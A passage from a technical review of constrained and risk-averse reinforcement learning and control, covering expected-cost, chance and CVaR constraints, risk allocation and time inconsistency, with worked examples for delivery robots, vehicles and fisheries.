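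The early bounds were very loose. Lu and colleagues calculate that halving the tolerated error multiplies the number of policy updates in Müller and colleagues' bound by about a thousand. In Lu and colleagues' own bound, which assumes a discounted problem and a well-chosen initial policy, halving the error multiplies the number by about eleven. Their proofs cover small problems whose states can be listed in a table, and policies built on a fixed set of features, but not the neural networks that most practitioners train.

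*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* instead suggests updating the Lagrange multiplier quickly and the policy slowly. Nearly all the two-speed papers its author found do the reverse. In a one-state simulation, only the slowly updated quantity converged, and the policy still oscillated before converging. The post does not give a complete proof.

Convergence resolves the problem of averaging over training, but the cost is still averaged over the policy's random choices. A final policy with p = 0.25 incurs a cost of 100 in a quarter of episodes.

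### Deterministic policies

One response is to forbid policies that choose actions at random. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that random decisions are hard to explain and to hold anyone accountable for.

Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost budget is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time. Suppose an episode starts in one of many places with equal probability, and each place offers a risky action with its own reward and cost. Choosing which risks to take is then the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A policy that may randomise can take a fraction of an item by taking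 a risk with some probability. It accepts risks in descending order of reward per point of cost and randomises on the first one that doesn't fit, so a single budget requires only one randomised choice.

With two limits, even deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies them is NP-hard. In 2000, Eugene Feinberg linked this problem to another NP-hard one, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once.

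McMahan's answer is an approximation scheme, which finds a policy within any chosen distance of the best one. It turns the problem around and looks for the cheapest policy that earns a given reward:

1. Attach to each state a demand, the average reward that the policy still has to earn from there.
2. At each step, pick an action and assign a demand to every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands covers the present one.
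3. Work backwards from the last step to find the lowest cost for every pair of state and demand. Dividing the demand among the next states is itself a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by taking the next states one at a time.
4. Round demands down to a coarse grid, so that there are few enough of them to compute.

Rounding down makes a demand easier to meet, so the rounding errors reduce the reward but never push the cost over the budget. The resulting policy is deterministic, but choosing an action requires keeping track of the current demand as well as the state.

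The running time is polynomial, but it grows with the seventh power of the episode length and the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 128. McMahan describes a faster variant. The scheme also requires rewards that are either non-negative or not too large. It handles expected-cost and almost-sure constraints one at a time, but not chance constraints or combinations of limits, because in general those problems have no efficient approximation.

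Requiring a deterministic policy removes only the agent's own randomness. In the one-choice example, that leaves the safe action as the only option. But the delivery robot policy that hit a person in 0.1% of runs was already deterministic. It met the expected-cost limit because expected cost also averages over randomness in the environment.

### Safe starts that pay for dangerous ones

An expected-cost constraint also averages over starting states. In the single-choice example with a budget of 25, if only half of all episodes offer the risky action and the rest cost nothing, the agent may take the risk in half of the episodes that offer it. If only a quarter of episodes offer it, the agent may take it every time, since 0.25 · 100 = 25.

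The behaviour permitted in the same dangerous situation depends on how often the agent starts somewhere else. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works through a two-state problem with the same result. A constrained problem may have no single policy that is best from every starting state, unlike an ordinary decision problem.

This matters when conditions change after training. An agent trained where a quarter of episodes offer the risk meets its cost limit exactly. If the operator moves it somewhere that every episode offers the risk, its average cost rises to 100, although neither the agent nor the dangerous situation has changed.

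### Limits that depend on what might have happened

The same pooling continues during an episode. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives a well-known example, which Chong, Miller and Adaska analyse with numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a junction, y, with two actions. Action a earns 10 per step, and action b earns 20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time.

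Judged from y, action b is better than a and well within the limit, but judged from the start it is forbidden, because the average, 0.5 · (20% + 10%) = 15%, exceeds the limit. The system therefore has to choose a at y because of what could have happened on the other branch, even though it knows by then that it isn't on that branch. Chong and colleagues calculate that the limit at y is 5%, since the other branch has used up the rest of the allowance. Haviv considered this a defect in constraints on averages, and showed that constraints on each individual run don't have it.

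The opposite case is more worrying for catastrophes. Suppose an agent reaches some unusual state in 1% of episodes and incurs no cost in the other 99%. A budget of 25 then allows an average cost of 2,500 from that state onwards. In Chong and colleagues' formula, the less likely a state is, the further its limit can be from the original one.

In November 2026, Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a constraint that closes this gap. After every history h that the policy can produce, the expected cost from then on must satisfy

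E[cost from now on | h] ≤ θ(s),

where s is the present state and θ(s) is a limit that the designer sets for it. Gan and Mandal discount later costs, but the idea does not depend on that.

With a limit of 25 in the unusual state, the agent can no longer incur a cost of 2,500 there. In the four-step example, a limit of 100 at every step rules out the single draw at the start, because once the agent has taken its first risk, it is certain to take three more, at a cost of 300. The policy that flips a coin at each step still satisfies the limit. So does the original one-choice policy with p = 0.25, because its expected cost is 25 at the moment of decision. The new constraint prevents earlier good luck from offsetting later danger, but it still averages over all future outcomes, including those of the agent's own coin flips.

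Designers also have to choose limits that some policy can meet. If they set a limit of 12.5% from every state in Haviv's example, no policy would comply, because nothing the system does can reduce the 20% in the bad region.

#### Why the agent needs a memory

Under an ordinary expected-cost constraint, an agent that runs indefinitely with discounted costs needs only its present state to choose its actions. Gan and Mandal give an example where this fails. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state. There, one action earns 1 and costs 1, and the other earns and costs nothing. The cost limit is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from every other state.

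An agent that sees only the present state cannot tell where the episode began, so it must never take the rewarding action, whereas an agent with memory can take it whenever the episode began in the second state. Gan and Mandal also proved that finding even a near-optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard.

Policies with memory are easier to compute than policies without it, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Value-set iteration computes them by keeping, for each state, a set of pairs of future reward and future cost that a compliant policy might achieve. It starts with sets that are certainly too large, then repeatedly discards pairs whose cost exceeds the state's limit and pairs that no choice of action can produce from those remaining at the next states. Rounding the pairs to a grid ensures that the process stops.

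At the start, the agent picks the pair with the highest reward as its target, and it updates the target after each step. The target contains all the agent needs to know about the past.

For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the problem size and the precision required. The policy comes close to the best possible reward and exceeds each limit by at most a small amount the designer chooses. The method needs a complete model of the environment, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of separate costs. Gan and Mandal's demonstration has four states and five actions.

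## Chance constraints per step and over a whole episode

A per-step chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step separately, while a joint one limits the probability of any violation during the whole episode, and these two probabilities can differ greatly.

Take a per-step limit of 1% and an episode of 100 steps. The share of episodes that fail depends on how the unsafe steps fall:

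- If the same 1% of runs are unsafe at every step, 1% of episodes fail.
- If each step fails independently, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of episodes fail.
- If every run has exactly one unsafe step, at a random moment, 100% of episodes fail.

All three satisfy the per-step limit, and all three have an average of one unsafe step per run.

Operators mostly care about risk over the whole run. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of an underwater vehicle whose owner wants to limit the chance of losing it during a mission, rather than at each instant. Engineers still use per-step limits because they are easy to compute. If the error in a vehicle's position follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), a 1% limit at one step requires a safety margin of 2.33 standard deviations between the planned path and the obstacle. The joint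 probability for the whole run depends on the errors at all the steps together, and no simple formula gives it.

### Splitting the allowance

Risk allocation turns a joint constraint back into per-step ones. The designer splits the allowed probability ε into shares ε₁, …, ε_T whose sum is at most ε, and requires

P(unsafe at step t) ≤ ε_t for every t.

By Boole's inequality, the probability of any unsafe step is then at most ε. The shares can also cover different obstacles within one step.

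With Gaussian error, the margin at step t is

σ_t · Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_t),

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the error at that step and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Splitting 1% evenly over 100 steps gives each step 0.01%, and the margin grows from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations. The price rises slowly after that, because the bell curve's tails thin out so fast: over 600 steps the margin is 4.15.

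Chance constraints can set a different probability limit for each kind of harm. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a small passenger aircraft that has to visit a scenic area and then reach its destination on time. Its plan allows a 1% chance of missing those goals but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

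### Taking the risk where it pays

Splitting the allowed risk evenly across steps is rarely best. Ono and Williams give the example of a racing car that must reach its goal quickly with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time only at corners, so a good driver keeps a thin margin there and a wide one everywhere else.

Their algorithm finds such a split by repeated adjustment:

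1. Give every step the same share, ε_t = ε/T.
2. Turn the shares into margins and find the best path that respects them. This is an ordinary planning problem with no randomness left in it.
3. Pick out the steps at which the path runs right along its margin. At all other steps the path has room to spare, and its true risk p_t is below ε_t.
4. At the steps with room to spare, cut the share to κε_t + (1 − κ)p_t, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
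5. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps that touch their margins, and return to step 2. Stop when the path no longer improves noticeably, or when every step touches its margin.

Suppose ε is 1%, the episode has 100 steps, and the path touches its margin only at the ten steps around a corner, with negligible true risk at the other ninety. With κ = 0.5, the first round halves the shares of those ninety steps, which frees 0.45% and raises each corner step's share from 0.01% to 0.055%. The corner margin shrinks from 3.72 to 3.26 standard deviations, and further rounds bring it close to 3.09. The path can't get worse between rounds, because step 4 still permits the current path and step 5 only loosens limits.

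There is no proof that the algorithm reaches the best split. However, *Iterative Risk Allocation* shows that for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, a convex objective and ε of at most 50%, the best split is the solution of a convex problem, so slower standard methods can find it. On 237 random problems, the algorithm's objective value was never more than 0.01 worse than that of the better of two such methods, where a typical value was 0.09. The algorithm took a third of a second on average, compared with about 30 seconds for the standard methods.

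They also compared the new method with ellipsoidal relaxation, an older way of bounding the joint probability that spreads risk evenly. In the test, an underwater vehicle had to fly low over the floor of Monterey Bay with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. The objective was to minimize average height above the seafloor, which was 99.3 with ellipsoidal relaxation and 55.2 with the new method. Particle control, which uses sampling, reached 51.1 but hit the seafloor in 8.5% of simulated runs, exceeding the limit.

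I would not credit all of that improvement to the better split.

With the ellipsoidal method, the vehicle hit the seafloor in fewer than one in 100,000 simulated runs, so the method's margins were far wider than even a uniform split of the risk under Boole's inequality would require.

Fixed splits remain common in model predictive control, where a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then replans. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, object that a fixed split gives a vehicle the same margins whether obstacles are near or far. Optimising the split is harder if the controller also chooses how strongly to correct for disturbances. The margin is the product of σ_t, which depends on the correction, and Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_t), which depends on the step's share of the risk, so the problem is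 nonconvex. The usual method alternates between the two, optimising one while holding the other fixed, and is not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. Barbosa and Löfberg instead compute several correction rules in advance and optimise the choice among them together with the split.

When a controller replans, a joint constraint on each plan may not limit the risk over the whole episode. If the controller replans at every step, looking 20 steps ahead, and each plan is allowed a 1% chance of failure, it may run a 1% risk at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of failure can then reach 63%, unless the controller deducts the risk it has already taken from later allowances.

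### How much Boole's inequality wastes

When 1% is split evenly over 100 steps and the path uses its full share at each one, the true failure probability can be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%:

- If failures at different steps exclude one another, it is exactly 1%, and Boole's inequality wastes nothing.
- If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ = 0.995%. The waste is about ε²/2, which is trivial for small ε.
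- If they coincide, it is 0.01%, and 99% of the allowance goes unused.

Ono and colleagues think most practical problems are closer to the case where failures are mutually exclusive. A vehicle can't hit two obstacles at once, and hitting one at some step usually doesn't mean it will collide at other steps. In both of Ono and Williams's tests, the true failure rate was just under 4% against a limit of 5%, so about a quarter of the allowed risk went unused.

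Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, are warier of the method because it ignores correlation over time. An unknown payload mass, for example, affects a drone in the same way throughout its flight. The margin also depends on the time step. Under an even split, checking the same journey at 10,000 moments instead of 100 raises the margin from 3.72 to 4.75 standard deviations, and checking it at a million raises the margin to 5.61. The real risk hardly changes, since the vehicle is in almost the same place from one moment to the next. In a narrow passage, a fine enough time step can leave no permitted path.

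### An exact method with one extra bit

Boole's inequality counts every unsafe step in an episode, whereas a joint constraint counts only the first. To handle the joint constraint exactly, a controller must know whether the episode has already become unsafe. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) showed in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that one extra bit of memory is enough. The bit b is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on, so the probability of a safe episode is the expected final value of b.

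Their goal is to minimise an operating cost, such as energy use, which is separate from the safety cost C. The method combines dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, with bisection:

1. Choose a bonus λ for finishing the episode with b = 1.
2. Working backwards, find the best action for each state, each value of b and each step, namely the one that minimises the expected remaining operating cost minus λ times the probability of finishing safely.
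3. Compute how often the resulting policy fails. If it fails more often than ε allows, the bonus was too small. Otherwise it was large enough.
4. Halve the interval that contains the right bonus and repeat.
5. When the interval is narrow, keep the policies from its two ends and draw one of them at the start of each run, with odds that make the overall failure probability exactly ε.

For example, if the two policies fail in 0.4% and 1.6% of runs, choosing between them with equal probability gives a failure rate of 1%. The optimum is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies, as with a single expected-cost limit. Each bisection halves the bound on how far the mixture's cost can exceed the optimal cost.

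Schmid and colleagues compared this exact method with a 2015 method by Masahiro Ono, Marco Pavone and others, which applies dynamic programming to Boole's inequality. The 2015 method adds a penalty of λ for every unsafe step, while the exact method adds it once per unsafe run. As a result, the 2015 method can choose the less safe of two policies. Suppose one policy becomes unsafe early in 10% of runs and stays unsafe for three steps, while another becomes unsafe in 20% of runs but only at the last step. The expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so if operating costs are equal, the 2015 method chooses the second policy, which fails twice as often, however large λ is.

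In simulations, a wheeled vehicle had to stay near a target while avoiding a forbidden area. With a 10% failure allowance, the exact method's average cost was 7,260, against 7,580 for the 2015 method. In a second layout, where the cheapest positions were forbidden, the costs were 4,122 and 5,822 with a 40% allowance. Both allowances are very large. When the designer requires near-perfect safety and it is achievable, the two methods become similar, so the gain in performance may be small for rare catastrophes.

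### Using up the allowance on purpose

The exact policies behave in ways few designers would want. Once the simulated vehicle had entered the forbidden area, it continued through, because b was already 0 and a longer violation added no penalty. Under the 2015 policy, the vehicle left the area as fast as it could.

An optimal policy may also break the limit deliberately. Suppose the safest policy fails by accident in 0.2% of runs and ε is 1%. An optimal policy will use the remaining 0.8% for deliberate failures where they improve the objective most. If every safe action in some situation does badly on the objective, the policy may choose an action that is likely to break the limit. The joint constraint allows this because P(violation) ≤ ε counts accidental and deliberate violations alike.

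Schmid and colleagues give the example of a fishery manager who wants the largest catch over 100 time steps, with at least a 75% chance that the stock never falls below 13 units, a level from which it almost never recovers. The exact policy catches 130 units on average, against 122 for the 2015 method, partly because it fishes whatever remains when the stock is already in danger. The 2015 method's policy also deliberately depletes the stock, but waits until near the end to avoid repeated penalties.

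Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They think the joint constraint suits systems that reset after each episode, run very many times, and have constraints that no longer matter once broken. Deliberate violations are harmless and save money when a building gets a little too warm on some afternoons, but they are much harder to accept when a violation is a crash.

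### Counting only the safe runs

In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (June 2026), Schmid, Miller and colleagues, members of the same group, propose a remedy. They argue that the operating cost of a failed run is often irrelevant. For example, the fuel a plane didn't burn because it crashed shouldn't count as a saving. They therefore minimise the cost of safe runs only, still subject to the joint constraint.

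If the method ignored only the failed runs, a policy could lower its average cost by crashing whenever the cost of a safe run was getting high. So the method also leaves out safe runs whose cost exceeds a threshold that depends on λ. The runs it counts must be safe and make up at least 1 − ε of the total. A high-cost run that it leaves out affects neither the objective nor the constraint, so crashing that run would not improve either one.

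The new formulation doesn't reward a policy for being safer than required. In the paper's smallest example, one action has a cost of 0 and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The designer asks for 25% safety. Under the standard formulation, the optimal policy chooses each action half the time, which gives exactly 25%. Under the new one, that policy is still optimal, but so is always choosing the second action, which gives 50%. Picking the safest of the tied policies requires a second optimisation. The group found no noticeable ties in the larger simulations.

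The controller has to track both the operating cost so far and whether the run has failed, which made the grid of states in the experiments 225 times larger. In the test, a delivery robot had to avoid obstacles and reach a target within 15 steps in at least 60% of runs. The table shows the average movement cost over 1,000 simulated runs in each of four layouts.

| Layout | Standard: all runs | Standard: failed runs | Standard: safe runs | Safe-optimal: all runs | Safe-optimal: failed runs | Safe-optimal: safe runs |
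| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the standard formulation, failed runs have almost no cost because the robot mostly stays near its starting point and never attempts the delivery. Raising the allowed failure probability makes the robot stay put in more runs but doesn't lower the cost of successful deliveries. The new formulation lowers the cost of safe runs by 1% to 24%, and its failures happen during risky manoeuvres close to obstacles.

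This comparison makes the new policy look safer than it is, because the experiment counts a robot that never sets off and a robot that hits an obstacle as the same kind of failure. The standard policy uses much of its 40% failure allowance on runs where the robot never sets off, which harms nobody, while the new policy uses it on runs where the robot passes close to an obstacle and hits it. A designer who cared about collisions would need a separate and much smaller allowance for them, as in the plan for the passenger aircraft.

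The group also used reinforcement learning to train neural-network policies on the new objective. Training took 91 to 132 minutes, compared with under two minutes for each dynamic-programming solve at a fixed λ, and gave worse results in every layout except the simplest. But dynamic programming becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, so larger problems may require reinforcement learning.

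### Chance constraints on total cost

So far a violation has meant entering an unsafe state. When the limit is on total cost, P(C > d) ≤ ε, a single bit is no longer enough, because the controller needs to know how much of the budget is left. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, published in September 2026, add the remaining budget b to the state. Let q_t(s, b) be the probability of eventually overspending from state s at step t with b left. For a policy that takes action a there,

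q_t(s, b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q_{t+1}(s′, b − γᵗc(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and q is 1 once the budget is negative. The method rounds the budget down and each cost up, so that the table has finitely many entries and any rounding error makes the policy look less safe than it is.

Lu and Yi discount later costs and assume that the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. At each entry, their algorithm uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data. The same samples can therefore certify any policy, even one chosen after looking at them. The optimisation remains hard, and their guarantee assumes that a solver for it exists.

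They tested the method on a small simulated power grid with a battery, where cost measured the overloading of transmission lines and ε was 15%. They compared it with an expected-cost limit of εd, which guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the new method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With perfect knowledge of the grid, however, the expected-cost limit lowered the return by only 0.2%, so the main advantage of the chance constraint here was that it needed less data.

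A chance constraint on total cost has the same weakness as the single bit, because q stays at 1 once the budget is exceeded. If the delivery robot has already exceeded it by scraping a car, hitting a pedestrian as well wouldn't count as a further violation.

### Systems that never stop

Discounting let Lu and Yi handle an episode of unlimited length, because costs far in the future add up to almost nothing. A joint limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state is not discounted. Suppose every step carries at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, whatever the controller does. The probability of lasting T steps is then at most (1 − 0.00001)^T, which is 37% after 100,000 steps and 0.005% after a million. This bound tends to zero, so over an unlimited episode no policy satisfies the constraint for any ε below 100%. Gaussian disturbances usually have this effect because they can be arbitrarily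 large. The exception is a system with a robust invariant set, meaning a set of safe states it can stay within under every possible disturbance.

Risk allocation has the same problem. A designer can split a 1% risk over infinitely many steps by giving half of it to the first step, a quarter to the second, and so on. But the margin grows with each step, reaching 5.6 standard deviations by the twentieth, and if the error doesn't shrink, the margin eventually exceeds the width of any bounded safe region.

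Engineers who run a system indefinitely tend to use per-step limits, or joint limits over a fixed period that they renew when it ends. The length of that period matters because a robot that meets a 1% limit every day, with failures independent from day to day, can have a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year.

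## Conditional value at risk and other risk measures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) counts the overshoot that a chance constraint ignores. Its formal definition starts from value at risk (VaR), the cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed:

VaR_α(C) = the smallest z for which P(C > z) ≤ α.

A limit on value at risk is equivalent to a chance constraint, since VaR_α(C) ≤ d holds exactly when P(C > d) ≤ α. The delivery robot's policy B, for example, scrapes a car in 5% of runs at a cost of 100 and otherwise costs nothing. Its 10% value at risk is 0, because only 5% of runs cost more than 0, and its 1% value at risk is 100. The 10% value at risk would still be 0 if a scrape cost a million. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the value at risk over all levels between 0 and α, so it includes the costs above VaR_α(C).

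The meaning of α varies between papers. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use it for the fraction of worst episodes, as this report does. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use it for the confidence level, so their α = 0.95 means averaging over the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level and α for the threshold z. Mixing up the conventions can change whether a policy meets its budget. Policy C hits a person in 0.1% of runs, at a cost of 5,000. Its CVaR is 100 over the worst 5% of runs but only 5.3 over the worst 95%, so under a budget of 10 it would fail the first test and pass the second.

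### The minimisation formula

Sorting works for a finished list of runs, but a planner needs a quantity that it can minimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev supplied one:

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }.

Raising z slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(C > z)/α times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than z, so the minimum is at the value at risk. There the formula equals the value at risk plus the average amount by which the costs of the worst fraction α of episodes exceed it.

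For policy B with α = 10% and z between 0 and 100, the expression is

z + 0.05 · (100 − z) / 0.1 = 50 + z/2,

which is smallest at z = 0, where it equals 50. A negative z does worse: z = −1 gives 59. With α = 1% the expression becomes 500 − 4z, and the minimum moves to z = 100, where the CVaR is 100.

Since the formula takes a minimum over z, any z gives an upper bound on CVaR, so finding one z for which the expression is at most d proves that the constraint holds. The expression is also convex in z, so any local minimum is a global minimum. With sampled costs, an average over the samples replaces E, and Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that choosing an investment portfolio then becomes a linear program.

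### What a CVaR limit implies

At the same budget, the constraints form a chain:

C ≤ d with probability one ⇒ CVaR_α(C) ≤ d ⇒ both E[C] ≤ d and P(C > d) ≤ α.

An almost-sure limit implies the CVaR limit because even the worst episodes then cost at most d. The proofs of the other two steps are short:

- **CVaR to expected cost.** For every z, C ≤ z + max(C − z, 0). Taking averages, and dividing the last term by α, which can only raise it, gives E[C] ≤ CVaR_α(C).
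- **CVaR to chance.** If more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than d, then all of the worst α cost more than d, and so does their average.

The reverse implications do not hold. In the opening table, policy D meets the CVaR limit but breaks the almost-sure one. Policy B meets the expected-cost limit and would also meet a 10% chance constraint, but it fails the CVaR limit.

The level matters in the last implication. A CVaR limit with α = 10% guarantees only a 10% chance constraint at the budget itself, though it says more about larger costs. If costs are never negative, then for any x above d,

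P(C ≥ x) ≤ αd / x.

This is Markov's bound with an extra factor of α. With α = 10%, the robot can hit a person in at most 0.02% of runs, compared with 0.2% under the expected-cost limit.

In the other direction, E[C] ≤ d implies only that CVaR_α(C) ≤ d/α, because the worst episodes cannot contribute more than the whole average.

### Coherence and reweighting

Why do researchers prefer CVaR to value at risk? The usual answer comes from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have. For costs, they are:

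- Adding a fixed amount to every episode's cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any positive factor.
- A policy that never costs more than another is no riskier.
- The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, a property called subadditivity.

Value at risk fails the last condition, subadditivity. Suppose the robot makes three independent runs under policy B. Each run has a 10% value at risk of 0, so the three values sum to 0. But the chance of at least one scrape is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so the value at risk of the three runs together is 100. Their combined CVaR is about 107, below the 150 obtained by adding their separate CVaRs.

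CVaR is subadditive, so the CVaR of a total cost is at most the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. Boole's inequality gives a similar bound for probabilities. If a designer limits the CVaR of collision costs to 6 and that of battery failure costs to 4, the CVaR of their total is at most 10, however the two are related. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, found that CVaR stays coherent when costs take discrete values, as they do in any finite sample. The mean is also coherent, so coherence alone does not make a measure cautious.

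CVaR is also the highest average cost that anyone could produce by changing the probabilities within a limit:

CVaR_α(C) = max E[ξC], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ multiplies the probability of each episode. With α = 10%, an imaginary adversary may make any outcome up to ten times more likely. For policy B, the adversary raises the chance of a scrape from 5% to 50%, which makes the average cost 50. For policy C, it raises the chance of hitting a person from 0.1% to 1%, and the average cost is also 50.

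A policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the expected-cost limit even if the designer's model understates some probabilities by a factor of up to 1/α. Ambiguity sets extend this idea to other kinds of error. But Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that multiplying probabilities affects only events with non-zero probability. It therefore cannot account for a hazard missing from the model.

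### Entropic risk

CVaR with α = 10% gives policies B and C the same score. Entropic risk separates them, because it weights costs exponentially:

(1/θ) · log E[exp(θC)].

The parameter θ > 0 sets the degree of caution. As θ shrinks, the measure approaches the average cost, and as θ grows, it approaches the largest possible cost. The measure is not coherent, since doubling every cost can more than double its value.

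Entropic value at risk restores coherence by adding log(1/α)/θ to the entropic risk and taking the minimum over θ. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives the equivalent reweighting. The adversary must keep the relative entropy of the new probabilities from the old ones within log(1/α). It can make a very rare event hundreds of times more likely because the individual multipliers are no longer capped.

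At α = 10%, the entropic value at risk is about 89 for policy B and about 2,160 for policy C. That ranking seems right for injuries, but the number for C depends almost entirely on a 0.1% probability, which the designer has to know accurately.

### A plan that stops being optimal

If a plan minimises average cost, the rest of it still minimises average cost from any state the agent reaches, but a plan that minimises CVaR at the start may no longer do so partway through.

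Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of a fault that costs 1,000 and ends the run. Otherwise it reaches a junction, where a detour always costs 200 and a short cut costs 300 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. With α = 10%:

| | CVaR judged from the start | CVaR judged from the junction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detour | 600 | 200 |
| Short cut | 642.5 | 150 |

The detour is better when risk is measured from the start, but the short cut is better when risk is measured from the junction. Faults make up half of the worst tenth of all runs, so the original measure counts only about the worst 5% of the runs that reach the junction, and the short cut costs 300 in nearly all of those. Reaching the junction rules out a fault, so the worst tenth measured from there also includes runs in which the short cut costs nothing.

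This is time inconsistency. Both calculations are correct, but they measure risk from different points in the episode. An operator who cares about whole episodes needs the robot to keep to the original plan, but a controller that replans at every step by minimising CVaR from its present state will take the short cut.

### Static and nested risk

The CVaR of an episode's total cost is a static risk measure. The alternative is nested risk, which applies CVaR afresh at every step to the immediate cost plus the risk of what follows:

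CVaR_α(c₀ + CVaR_α(c₁ + CVaR_α(c₂ + …))).

Each inner CVaR uses the information the agent has at that step. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, discuss how the arrival of information makes risk over several periods different from risk over one, and describe cases where a planner can compute risk recursively. Nested risk is one of these cases, so the planner can work backwards from the last step as usual, and its plan remains optimal at later steps.

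Nested CVaR is hard to interpret. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 1 with probability 10%. The nested CVaR with α = 10% is 10, the cost of a run in which every step goes wrong, which happens once in ten billion runs. The static CVaR is 2.85. Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than static CVaR. In the junction example, it selects the short cut and gives a risk of 575, although the worst tenth of episodes cost 642.5 on average, so a designer who set a limit of 600 on that average would accept a policy that exceeds it.

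Planning for static CVaR needs an extra state variable. For a fixed z, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev reduces the problem to minimising the average of max(C − z, 0), where C is the total cost. The planner can solve this by working backwards in time if the extra variable tracks how much of the allowance z remains. An outer search then finds the best z. Lu and Yi used the same kind of extra variable for chance constraints on total cost.

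With z = 200, the detour at the junction uses exactly the allowance and the short cut exceeds it by 5 on average, so the planner takes the detour and the total is 200 + 0.05 · 800/0.1 = 600. With z = 0, the planner takes the short cut and the total is 642.5, so the search keeps z = 200.

### The flawed shortcut

The remaining allowance can be any number, so the table of states is large. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. If the adversary multiplies the probability of reaching a state by ξ, the method continues from that state with a CVaR at level αξ. In the junction example, the adversary multiplies the fault's probability by ten and roughly halves the probability of reaching the junction, so the level at the junction falls from 10% to 5.3%. At that level the short cut has a CVaR of 285 and the detour 200, so the method correctly selects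 the detour.

Hau and colleagues showed that this method can still fail, no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, restated here with costs instead of rewards, each episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the planner minimizes CVaR over the worst half of episodes. State 2 always costs 90. In state 1, a safe action always costs 100, and a gamble costs 150 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise. Choosing the safe action gives a CVaR of 100 and choosing the gamble gives 114, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 100, but the method gives 96.

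The method goes wrong by letting the agent choose its action after the adversary has chosen the weights. A real agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then chooses the worst weights for that policy. Against the safe action, it puts all the weight on state 1. Under the method, the agent would respond to those weights by switching to the gamble, whose average cost in state 1 is only 60. The adversary therefore does best by putting 60% of the weight on state 1, which gives 0.6 · 100 + 0.4 · 90 = 96.

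The method evaluates a fixed policy correctly, which may be why researchers overlooked the flaw for eight years. Several later algorithms had built on the method, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. A similar published decomposition for entropic value at risk fails even for a fixed policy. Planning with the accumulated cost avoids the problem. So does a decomposition of value at risk, because its weights are chosen favourably, as the policy is, and the order of the two choices therefore makes no difference.

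Godbout and Durand proved that the risk-level method never overestimates a policy's CVaR but can underestimate it, so a policy that violates a safety limit can appear to satisfy it. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy on the enlarged states is optimal for every initial α, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution.

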